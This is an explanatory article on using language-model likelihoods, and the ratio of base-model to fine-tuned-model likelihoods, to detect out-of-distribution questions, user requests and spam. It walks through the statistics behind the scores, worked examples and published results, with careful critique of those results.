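# Likelihood scores for detecting out-of-distribution questions in language models

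## What the scores measure and how they are computed

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. A chatbot writes an answer by drawing one piece at a time from these probabilities. Developers often train a base model on a very large, mixed collection of text, then train it further on a narrower collection, such as worked maths problems or court opinions. The resulting fine-tuned model does better on its own subject but can do worse on others.

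Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, described inputs unlike the training data as an important potential source of errors, and tested a measure of novelty on a neural network for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. A language model already assigns a probability to whatever a user types, so using that probability to measure novelty takes little extra computation. Some scores use the probability directly. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, instead compare the probabilities from the base model and the fine-tuned model, both of which many developers already have.

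### Foreign questions and hard questions

For a fine-tuned model, "in-distribution" refers to the fine-tuning data. MetaMath-7B is a version of the general model Llama 2 fine-tuned on maths problems, so a word problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs at a market is in-distribution for it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model works through the arithmetic of this problem and gets the correct answer, 18 dollars. They also asked it a general yes-or-no question, whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. It replied that 30 of the 50 states have them, calculated that this is 60%, took 60% of 50, and gave 30 as its final answer instead of yes or no. It answered another general question by repeating one empty sentence over and over.

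The nuclear question is out-of-distribution because nothing like it was in the maths problems, even though the base model could probably answer it. A competition problem that MetaMath-7B gets wrong is hard but still in-distribution, and a word problem that leaves out the price of the eggs is unanswerable even though its wording is typical of the training data. Rejecting inputs because they lie far from the training data is usually called *novelty rejection*. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, treats estimates of data density as well suited to it. A score of this kind does not estimate whether an answer is correct. A hard maths question calls for a better maths model, whereas an out-of-distribution question can go to a general model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using their score to choose between the maths model and the general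 one.

### From token probabilities to the likelihood of a text

The pieces that a language model reads and writes are called tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is the product of the probability of each token given those before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

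This product is the raw likelihood. It shrinks so quickly as the text gets longer that programs work with its logarithm. If a text has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the raw likelihood is 0.01 and the log-likelihood is about −4.6. All logarithms here and below are natural logarithms.

Each additional token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so long texts tend to have low likelihoods whatever they are about. Dividing the log-likelihood by $T$ gives a per-token average, and the exponential of the negative average is the perplexity, which is 4.6 for the three-token text. The sum and the average can rank texts in opposite orders. For example, a text of 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −2 has a sum of −20, and a text of 100 tokens with an average of −1 has a sum of −100. The short text has the higher likelihood, but the long text is more predictable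 per token, with a perplexity of 2.7 compared with 7.4.

Training a language model lowers the negative log-likelihood of the training texts, so standard software already computes it as the training loss. This is why Zhang and colleagues advertise their method as three lines of code. However, their formulas use the probability of a whole text, which makes the log-likelihood a sum over tokens, while common software libraries return a loss averaged over tokens by default. They do not state which they used, and the choice can change a ranking, as the worked example below shows.

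### Why a ratio of two probabilities

It seems natural to call a text foreign when its likelihood under the fine-tuned model is low. But low compared with what? Statistics has an old answer. Write $p_{in}$ for the distribution of in-distribution texts and $p_{out}$ for that of the foreign ones. Deciding where a text $x$ came from is then a test between two hypotheses, and the quantity to compute is

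$$r(x) = \frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}.$$

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, no other test catches more of the foreign texts at the same rate of false alarms than the test that flags $x$ whenever $r(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, build their case for likelihood ratios on this lemma. They add a Bayesian version. If a share $\alpha$ of all incoming texts is foreign, the probability that $x$ is one of them is

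$$P(\text{foreign} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\, r(x)}},$$

which rises with $r(x)$. With one foreign text in ten, a ratio of 9 makes the odds even, and a ratio of 100 makes the text foreign with a probability of about 92%.

A toy example from the same work shows how far the ratio can depart from $p_{in}$ alone. The in-distribution data are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the foreign data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The foreign numbers therefore cluster near zero, where the in-distribution density peaks. Their average log-density under the correct in-distribution model is about −0.92, against −1.42 for the in-distribution numbers, so a detector that looks for low density ranks the two groups backwards even with a perfect model. The ratio corrects this because it exceeds 1 only for numbers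 within about 0.22 of zero. Flagging that interval catches 97% of the foreign numbers and raises a false alarm on 17% of the others. No score can remove these false alarms, because the two distributions overlap.

The lemma requires $p_{out}$, which is unknown because a developer cannot list in advance the foreign questions that users will ask. A detector still needs some assumption about foreign data. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite a proof that in-distribution data alone are not enough to learn perfect detection of every kind of foreign data. Bishop assumed that $p_{out}$ has the same value $c$ everywhere. The ratio then becomes $c/p_{in}(x)$, and ranking texts by it is the same as ranking them by how low their raw likelihood is. Järve and colleagues show that raw likelihood is then an optimal detector,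 in the sense that it produces the best possible ranking. Using raw likelihood therefore means assuming that foreign data are uniformly distributed.

For text, that is a strange assumption. A uniform distribution over strings of a given length is a monkey at a typewriter, and almost everything it types is gibberish. Users who wander off the subject of a maths model type English. Zhang and colleagues picture three nested sets, with the sentences of one domain inside all human language, and human language inside all possible strings of characters. Foreign questions belong to the middle set, so the stand-in for $p_{out}$ should cover human language and little else. A base model, trained on an enormous range of text, is the obvious candidate. Their score for any text is

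$$S(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the base model and $\theta'$ for those of the fine-tuned one. A higher value means more out-of-distribution. (Readers who go to the paper should follow its formulas: one sentence there describes the ratio the other way up. Zhang and Wischik also write some of their ratios with $p_{in}$ on top.)

The idea of a stand-in came from work on images. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used a second model that captures the background of a picture without its content. In one test, the in-distribution data were photographs of objects and the out-of-distribution data were house numbers. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.095, and the ratio raised it to 0.931. AUROC measures ranking quality, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Other researchers used the compressed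 size of an image file as the stand-in, or a general model of images, which is the closest equivalent to a base language model. Jin and colleagues had already compared a pretrained GPT-2, an early and small language model, with its fine-tuned version in 2022, and found that the ratio performed worse than their own method. Zhang and colleagues attributed that result to the size of the model.

One might object that a base model has also read plenty of maths, so that it is not a model of foreign text at all. In theory this does no harm. Suppose a share $\pi$ of what the base model covers is in-domain and the rest follows some other distribution $p_{other}$. Then

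$$\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{in}(x)} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\frac{p_{other}(x)}{p_{in}(x)},$$

and this rises and falls with the ratio that the lemma asks for, so the ranking is the same.

Two other conditions are harder to meet. The foreign questions that users ask have to resemble $p_{other}$, and the fine-tuned model has to match $p_{in}$, even though it starts as a copy of the base model and keeps much of what that model learned. The logarithm of the score is near zero if fine-tuning did not change the probability of a text, and negative if fine-tuning raised it. In practice, the score therefore measures how much fine-tuning changed the probability of a text, and it detects foreign text only to the extent that fine-tuning raised the probability of in-domain text more than that of foreign text.

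### Four scores for a question and its answer

A user's question is often a single short line, with few tokens in which two models could differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer first and use the answer as further evidence, on the observation that it gives pertinent answers to in-domain questions and unreasonable ones to foreign questions. Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, a later method for filtering prompts, likewise takes the response into account and reports better detection for it. With $q$ for the question and $a$ for the generated answer, there are four ratios to consider:

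$$S_q = \frac{p_\theta(q)}{p_{\theta'}(q)}, \qquad S_a = \frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_{\theta'}(a)}, \qquad S_{q,a} = \frac{p_\theta(q,a)}{p_{\theta'}(q,a)}, \qquad S_{a\mid q} = \frac{p_\theta(a\mid q)}{p_{\theta'}(a\mid q)} = \frac{S_{q,a}}{S_q}.$$

The question score $S_q$ uses only the question. The joint score $S_{q,a}$ treats the question and answer as one continuous text. The conditional score $S_{a\mid q}$ uses only the answer's tokens, but both models receive the question as context. The three scores are related by $\log S_{a\mid q} = \log S_{q,a} - \log S_q$. This holds when the log scores are sums over tokens, but generally not when they are per-token averages.

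General work on novelty detection makes a similar distinction between the joint and the conditional case. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) gives the example of bicycle rentals, where a count that is ordinary at five in the afternoon may be very odd at three in the morning. Similarly, an answer can be ordinary text but an odd reply to the question.

The answer score $S_a$ comes from running the model on the answer alone, with no text before it. In probability theory, $p(a)$ usually means the average of $p(a\mid q)$ over all questions, weighted by how often each occurs, but that average is impossible to compute. The score used here has no fixed relation to $p(q)$ or $p(a\mid q)$, and it cannot be calculated from the other three scores.

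A property of the conditional score follows from where the answer comes from. The fine-tuned model wrote it, so that model tends to find it likely. If it draws the answer from its unmodified probabilities, the average of $\log S_{a\mid q}$ over possible answers is

$$\mathbb{E}\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(a\mid q)}{p_{\theta'}(a\mid q)}\right) = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\big) \le 0,$$

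where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Negative values are thus normal for in-domain and foreign questions alike. Only their size can separate the two.

To score a question, one proceeds as follows.

1. Let the fine-tuned model generate an answer. (For $S_q$, skip this step.)
2. Run both models over the text and record the log-probability of every token.
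3. Add up the log-probabilities over the tokens that count, and subtract the fine-tuned model's total from the base model's.
4. Flag the question if the result lies above a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues give no rule for choosing a threshold because the metrics they report don't need one. A developer can set the threshold using in-distribution questions held back from training. With 1,000 such questions, a threshold at the fiftieth-highest score will falsely flag about 5% of future in-distribution questions. Measuring the share of out-of-distribution questions that the detector catches requires testing it on out-of-distribution questions.

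The scores differ in how much computation they need. $S_q$ takes one short run of each model over the question alone, so the system can reject a question before generating an answer. The other scores require a finished answer. Generating it is the slow part because the model produces tokens one at a time. A 300-token answer takes 300 sequential steps, whereas a model can score a finished text of that length in a single run. One run of each model over the question and answer together gives $S_q$, $S_{q,a}$ and $S_{a\mid q}$, while $S_a$ needs another run of each model over the answer alone. Both models also have to be in memory. If the developers fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, the two models can share one copy of the base weights.

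### A worked example

The log-probabilities in this table are invented. They describe a maths model with one question from its domain and one foreign question.

| Text scored | In-domain, base | In-domain, fine-tuned | In-domain, log score | Foreign, base | Foreign, fine-tuned | Foreign, log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question ($S_q$) | −30 | −32 | 2 | −25 | −26 | 1 |
| Answer alone ($S_a$) | −55 | −40 | −15 | −50 | −47 | −3 |
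| Question and answer ($S_{q,a}$) | −70 | −52 | −18 | −65 | −61 | −4 |
| Answer given question ($S_{a\mid q}$) | −40 | −20 | −20 | −40 | −35 | −5 |

The foreign question should have the higher score in every row, and it does in three of them. In the first row, the in-domain question scores 2 and the foreign one 1, so $S_q$ ranks the pair wrongly, as it also does in many real comparisons with a maths model. In this example, fine-tuning slightly lowered the probability of both questions, with a larger drop for the in-domain one. It had a greater effect on the answers, raising their log-probability given their questions by 20 units for the in-domain answer and 5 for the foreign one.

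The joint score is the sum of the question score and the conditional score. It is 2 − 20 = −18 for the in-domain question and 1 − 5 = −4 for the out-of-distribution question. This order is correct because the conditional scores differ by more than the question scores do. If the in-domain question had scored 20 instead of 2, its joint score would have been 0, and the order would have been wrong even with the same conditional scores.

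Answer length can also undo the result. Suppose the in-domain answer is a worked solution of 50 tokens and the foreign answer is a single line of 10. If their conditional log scores, averaged per token, are −0.4 and −0.5, the averaging makes the in-domain question look like the foreign one, even though the models are the same.

### How to read the reported results

The most common summary of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of out-of-distribution questions caught against the share of in-distribution questions wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution question scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution questions have log scores of −20, −12 and −6, and two out-of-distribution questions have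 −9 and −5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83. Taking the logarithm of a score does not change AUROC, because only the order matters.

FPR95 describes a single point on the curve, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class. It is a harsher measure because a few foreign questions with very low scores can lower the threshold until it flags many in-distribution questions. Zhang and colleagues report one result for a law model with an AUROC of 0.92 and an FPR95 of 0.31. Publications differ on which class counts as positive. In Zhang and colleagues' results for a medical model, every FPR95 is a multiple of 0.002, whichever set of foreign questions they used, which suggests that the false positives come from a fixed set of 500 in-distribution questions and that foreign questions are the positive class.

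AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, is easier to misread. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the positive class, and recall is the share of the positive class that the detector flags. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test, so a value of 0.3 may be good or very poor depending on that share.

Zhang and colleagues label their AUPR column as if foreign questions were the positives, but for the question-answering results this looks like a mistake. In one test of a larger MetaMath model, $S_a$ has an AUROC of 0.4958, which is about chance, and an AUPR of 0.0891. At chance, AUPR roughly equals the share of positives, so the positives should make up about 9% of the items. The smaller class in that test is the in-distribution set, GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, while the foreign set, SQuAD 2.0, has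 nearly 12,000 in its public development set. AUROC and FPR95 are therefore safer to compare for these experiments.

An AUROC far below 0.5, unlike one near 0.5, means that the score separates the two groups well but in the wrong direction. For example, with the law model and PIQA, a set of foreign questions about everyday physical tasks, the conditional score had an AUROC of 0.0045, meaning that the foreign question scored higher in fewer than one in 200 pairs. This separation is almost perfect, and reversing the score's sign raises the AUROC to 0.9955.

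Deciding whether to flip the score's sign requires out-of-distribution examples, which the developer is assumed not to have when setting up the detector. A sign that suits one model can also ruin detection for another. On the same PIQA questions, the conditional score of MetaMath-7B, with GSM8K as the in-distribution set, reached 0.9944 without a flip, and flipping the sign would turn that into 0.0056. A two-sided rule, which flags scores that are either unusually low or unusually high for in-distribution questions, would avoid the choice, but it would have to split the permitted false alarms between the two ends. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a rule.

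## News posts, user requests and spam: raw likelihood against the likelihood ratio

In the simplest use of these scores, a system decides whether a text, such as an email or a request to a voice assistant, resembles the model's training data, without generating an answer. Researchers had problems with raw likelihood on images before they did on text, and they began using likelihood ratios to address those problems.

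### Foreign images with a high likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model assigned higher likelihoods to images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to new photographs from CIFAR-10, although the researchers had expected the SVHN likelihoods to be low. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the average negative log-probability of each number that makes up an image, so a lower value means a higher likelihood. The house numbers averaged 2.39 and the new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46. Each image has 3,072 of these numbers, so the log-likelihood of a whole image was on average about 3,300 bits higher for the house numbers.

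The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model. The likelihoods of the foreign images were higher as a whole, not just for a few odd images. The effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap for a simplified version of Glow by the mean and variance of the two sets of images and the shape of the model's density. The toy example in the previous section, where a narrow distribution sits at the peak of a wide one, has a similar structure.

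In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues argued that an image's background can distort its likelihood. They treated an image as a background plus an object, each contributing its own factor to the likelihood. In the test with clothing and digits, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and pictures of digits are mostly black. They trained a second model on copies of the training images with some pixels replaced at random. This destroys the objects but keeps the general statistics of the background, so dividing the first model's likelihood by the second's should cancel the background's contribution. Using this ratio raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996.

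They also tried the method on DNA, which is closer to text because it is a sequence of symbols. The in-distribution data were fragments from ten classes of bacteria, and the out-of-distribution data came from classes that scientists discovered later. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which can be high in both known and unknown bacteria. The ratio raised AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, a much smaller gain than on images, probably because the new bacteria were related to the known ones. Detection was better for bacteria that were genetically more distant from the training classes.

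The second model is the weak point of this remedy. Ren, Liu and colleagues chose how many pixels to replace by testing on a separate set of foreign images, which a developer may not have. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports results for the same ratio on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using four ways of disturbing the training images. Three gave AUROCs between 0.913 and 0.947, and the fourth, a random disturbance, gave 0.050. Even the best of the four fell to 0.312 when the SVHN images were much brighter than usual. With a pretrained language model as the second model, the developer doesn't have to choose a disturbance, but is still making a particular guess about what foreign data look like.

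### Newsgroup posts and the effect of length

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with large language models. For their test on clearly foreign texts, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups, and scored texts from other collections. They took the set-up from *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), by Uppaal, Hu and Li. These are the AUROCs for the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

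| Foreign texts | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi30K (image captions) | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| News Category (news items) | 0.014 | 1.000 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs for a reasoning test) | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| RTE (sentence pairs for a reasoning test) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |

On the first five sets, raw likelihood ranks more than nine in ten pairs backwards. AUPR is again a poor guide. Against IMDB, raw likelihood had nearly the same AUROC with Llama-2-7B (0.755) as with Mistral-7B (0.767), but the AUPRs were 0.311 and 0.943, respectively.

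It is not entirely clear which model produced the raw likelihoods. The formula uses the symbol for the base model, but Zhang and colleagues also use that symbol elsewhere for a model of the in-distribution data. The raw likelihoods seem more likely to have come from the fine-tuned model, because raw likelihood reaches 0.960 in the test on user requests below, and there is no obvious reason why a base model would assign so much higher likelihood to requests about alarms and the weather than to other requests.

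They attribute the low values to the length of the newsgroup posts, which are much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE and so receive lower likelihoods. IMDB fits this explanation well. Its reviews are a paragraph or more, and it is the only set in the table on which raw likelihood ranks most pairs correctly.

This also helps answer the earlier question of whether Zhang and colleagues summed or averaged the log-probabilities. Averaging would have removed most of the penalty for length, so they almost certainly summed them, at least for raw likelihood.

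They did not report results for perplexity, which might have fixed the problem, but Arora, Huang and He (2021) ran a very similar test in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on IMDB reviews and used the short sentences of SST-2 as out-of-distribution texts. AUROC rose from close to 0 with the summed log-likelihood to 0.969 with perplexity, which corrects for length, on the same texts and with the same kind of model.

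Perplexity would therefore probably have removed most of the reversal on 20 Newsgroups too. It is harder to guess how good the result would have been, because newsgroup posts can contain email addresses and signatures, which are hard to predict and could make the posts look out-of-distribution.

Zhang and colleagues say their low AUROCs resemble earlier results with images. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because Nalisnick and colleagues compared images of equal size and had already divided by the number of dimensions. They still found the paradox after this correction, whereas in film reviews the correction removes most of the effect.

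Perplexity can also rank texts backwards for reasons unrelated to length. In another test, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the foreign set, they used pairs in which the phrase "and true is true" appears five times at the end of one sentence. AUROC was 0.196, because a repeated phrase quickly becomes very predictable. It was 0.045 for pairs in which one sentence copies the other except for an antonym. The likelihood ratio might do better, since a base model also assigns high likelihood to repetition and the effect could cancel, but this would need testing.

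Length can also make the ratio look better than it is. The log ratio is a sum over tokens too, so it can be larger in magnitude for a long text. If fine-tuning on the newsgroup posts had raised the log-probability of every token in every English text by 0.1, a post of 300 tokens would score −30 and a sentence of 20 tokens would score −2. The ratio would then separate posts from sentences almost perfectly by length alone, regardless of their subject. The 1.000 against IMDB is more convincing than the other perfect scores because the texts in both datasets are long.

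Even so, this is an easy test. Uppaal, Hu and Li scored 1.000 on SST-2 and 0.990 on IMDB by measuring distances between the internal activations of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that they had not fine-tuned. Several methods that train a classifier on the newsgroup labels also scored above 0.94 on both. Near-perfect results on these texts show that the ratio avoids the failure of raw likelihood, but they reveal little about how well it works when foreign and familiar texts look alike.

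### Short requests to an assistant

Requests to a voice assistant are a better test of that. They are all short, so length has much less influence, and a foreign request can look much like a familiar one. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, created a dataset of such requests, ROSTD. They started from 43,000 requests about things like alarms and the weather. Annotators looked at examples of every kind of request, then wrote sensible English sentences that fit none of them. Two other people checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The result was 4,590 foreign sentences, including "fix a pot of coffee" and a question about how much the user spent yesterday. The average length in the dataset is about seven words.

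Zhang and colleagues used ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150. SNIPS has seven kinds of request and no foreign ones, so they removed weather requests and restaurant bookings from the training data and treated those as foreign. CLINC150 has 150 kinds of request and a separate set of requests that fit none of them. The table below gives their AUROCs, again with Llama-2-7B. The last two columns are from their reruns of earlier methods on the same data.

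| Dataset | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Contrastive learning (Jin and colleagues) | Method with class labels (Podolskiy and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.902 | 0.982 |

Raw likelihood no longer fails here, as the length explanation predicts. The ratio still improves on it in every row, and this is stronger evidence for the ratio than the newsgroup results because length can explain less of the improvement.

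The ratio performs well except on CLINC150, where its FPR95 is 38%. An assistant that relied on it there would turn away more than a third of the requests it was built to handle. The method with class labels has an FPR95 of 9%. It measures how far the model's internal activations for a request lie from those for each known class, so it needs training data sorted into classes.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the label-based method leads on CLINC150 because the dataset has so many classes. Its 150 labels describe the familiar requests in more detail than the 13 in ROSTD or the five in their version of SNIPS. This is plausible, and it fits the fact that labels bring almost no benefit on ROSTD and none on SNIPS. But CLINC150's in-distribution requests also cover a wide range of everyday subjects, so a model fine-tuned on them may end up closer to the base model, which would weaken the ratio.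 Merging the 150 labels into a few broad groups and running both methods again could separate the two explanations. Gangal and colleagues did something similar on ROSTD, where they merged 12 classes into three, and the results of their own label-based detector hardly changed.

### Earlier ratios with smaller models

Gangal and colleagues had already applied the idea of a second model to text, and they believed they were the first to do so. They used LSTMs, an older and much smaller type of neural network. They trained one LSTM on the familiar requests and the other on copies of those requests in which each word had a one-half probability of being replaced by a random word. They drew the replacements with equal probability for every word, in proportion to a word's frequency, or in proportion to the square root of its frequency.

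They wrote that the ratio always outperformed likelihood alone, but on ROSTD, without labels, only one of its three versions had a higher AUROC. Likelihood alone scored 0.954, while the ratio scored 0.947 with equal probabilities, 0.936 with frequencies and 0.964 with square roots. All three versions also had a higher false positive rate at 95% recall than likelihood alone. On SNIPS, likelihood alone had a lower AUROC of 0.817, and every version of the ratio improved on it, with the best reaching 0.940. The choice of noise affects results for text much as the choice of disturbance did for images.

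Their best detector on ROSTD combined the ratio with a model that learned from class labels, and reached an AUROC of 0.982. Zhang and colleagues reran this earlier work and listed it among the methods without labels, with an AUROC of 0.981. That score is much closer to the original 0.982 than to the 0.964 of the best version without labels, so they may have run the version with labels. If so, the ratio Zhang and colleagues proposed beat a stronger competitor than their table indicates.

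Jin and colleagues were the first of these groups to use a pretrained model, GPT-2, as the base. They included the ratio only as a baseline for their own method, contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent similar texts close together and different texts far apart. Contrastive learning beat the ratio, and Zhang and colleagues attributed this to GPT-2's small size.

This makes some sense, because a base model has to represent human language in general, and a small model trained on less text does that less well. However, nobody in this exchange has tested the effect of model size separately. Zhang and colleagues reran contrastive learning on their own division of the data, but they did not report the GPT-2 ratio on it. Their advantage is also small on two of the three datasets (0.004 on ROSTD and 0.015 on CLINC150). Testing a series of models from one family, from GPT-2's size upwards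 and all fine-tuned in the same way, would show whether size matters.

### Spam

Spam filtering puts the same method to practical use. The in-distribution data are genuine messages, and spam is foreign. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on genuine messages only and tested it on four collections. In a second version they also fine-tuned the base model on spam, so that the top of the ratio became a model of spam rather than of language in general. The AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

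| Dataset | Raw likelihood | Ratio, no spam in training | Ratio, base model fine-tuned on spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ling-Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

The likelihood ratio is far better than raw likelihood on Enron and Ling-Spam. It is clearly worse on text messages, where its false positive rate at 95% recall is 49%, compared with 9% for raw likelihood. The two are nearly tied on SpamAssassin, where raw likelihood has the lower false positive rate (10% against 30%) but the ratio has the higher AUPR.

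Zhang and colleagues assume that out-of-distribution text is ordinary language, and they attribute the exceptions to cases where it isn't. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, and SpamAssassin emails contain headers and other structured data. A base model assigns such text a low likelihood, so the numerator of the ratio is small and the score is too low to mark the spam as out-of-distribution.

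The last column of the table supports part of this. Replacing the general model with a model of spam raised the AUROC on text messages from 0.866 to 1.000. The model of genuine messages did not change, so the lower score must have come from using the general model to represent out-of-distribution text. But this result does not show whether misspelling was the reason the general model represented spam poorly.

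There is reason to doubt the misspelling explanation. Suppose a misspelled word has a log-probability of −12 under both models. It lowers the raw log-likelihood by 12, which helps raw likelihood catch the message, but adds nothing to the log ratio. Misspelling can therefore explain why raw likelihood does well and why the ratio lacks a useful signal. For the ratio to rank a spam message below a genuine one, however, fine-tuning on genuine messages must have raised the probability of the spam message more than that of the genuine one. Odd spellings do not obviously cause that. Genuine text messages also contain abbreviations and misspellings, and a model that learns these will assign them a higher probability in spam too.

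A result from Arora and colleagues weakens the other half of the explanation. They tested perplexity on MNLI pairs with random spelling errors in one word of a sentence, and AUROC was 0.439, slightly worse than guessing. Scattered spelling errors are evidently not enough to make a text detectable by perplexity. Spam may contain many more of them, so the result does not refute the explanation.

Message length could also explain both columns. Suppose a genuine message has 15 tokens and a spam message has 40. If the average log-probability per token is −3 for the genuine message and −3.5 for the spam, the totals are −45 and −140, and raw likelihood ranks the pair correctly, mostly because the spam is longer. Suppose also that fine-tuning raised the log-probability by 1 per token in the genuine message and by 0.5 in the spam. The log ratios are then −15 and −20, so the spam looks more familiar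 than the genuine message, even though fine-tuning had only half as much effect on each of its tokens. Zhang and colleagues did not report message lengths or scores averaged per token. Either would show whether length was responsible, and correcting the spelling before scoring would test their own explanation.

Genuine emails also have headers. A model fine-tuned on genuine emails with headers should learn their format, so unusual structure alone would not mark an email as spam.

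The genuine mail in both Enron and Ling-Spam covers narrow subjects. Enron's is one company's correspondence, and Ling-Spam's comes from a mailing list for linguists. Fine-tuning can make such mail much more probable without doing the same for advertisements. Personal text messages, by contrast, can be about anything. This difference in subject range may matter more than spelling, though four datasets are too few to tell.

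A developer who already has examples of spam does not need likelihood scores. Zhang and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on both spam and legitimate messages for comparison, and it had AUROCs from 0.985 to 1.000 on the four collections. The likelihood ratio computed without spam examples is useful when none exist yet, or when spammers keep changing what they send.

### Seven billion parameters against thirteen

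Zhang and colleagues ran most of these tests with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. If the ratio works better in larger models, as they argue in reply to Jin and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter model should do better wherever there is room for improvement.

| Test | Ratio, 7B | Ratio, 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups against IMDB | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD | 0.994 | 0.994 |
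| SNIPS | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| CLINC150 | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| Enron | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Ling-Spam | 0.967 | 0.933 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.960 | 0.941 |
| SMS | 0.866 | 0.810 |

The larger model has no room to improve on the newsgroup test, and its scores on user requests are almost the same as the smaller model's. The figures are averages over five runs with no measure of how much the runs varied, so a difference of 0.002 means little. The larger model is worse on three of the four spam collections, and on text messages its false positive rate at 95% recall is 76%, compared with 49% for the smaller model.

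The cause could be the fine-tuning rather than the model's size. Zhang and colleagues used the same LoRA settings throughout, adjusting only the learning rate and the length of training, and settings that suit the smaller model may not suit the larger one. Or a larger base model may already predict genuine messages well, which leaves less for fine-tuning to change. The results are consistent with the claim that GPT-2 was too small, since it has far fewer parameters than either model. But they show that a developer who already has a 7-billion-parameter model should not expect a larger one to help.

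### Changes of style and changes of meaning

The datasets in these tests differ from the training data in different ways. A newsgroup post and a film review differ in almost everything, while a request to book a restaurant and a request to play a song may differ only in what the user wants. In 2021, Arora and colleagues distinguished two similar kinds of shift for models that sort texts into classes. A *background shift* is a change in the features of a text that don't help to decide its class. For example, film and book reviews use much the same words of praise or complaint, which decide whether a review is positive, but differ in background words such as "movie". A *semantic shift* happens when a text belongs to a class that was missing from the training data.

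They compared the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2 with the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier of about the same size on 14 pairs of datasets. A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class. Perplexity was the better detector on 11 of the 12 pairs with a background shift. For example, with SST-2 as the in-distribution data and Yelp reviews of businesses as the out-of-distribution data, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.575 for confidence. Confidence was better on both pairs with a semantic shift. When the classifier had learned five categories of news and the out-of-distribution texts came from the other 36, confidence had an AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.602 for perplexity.

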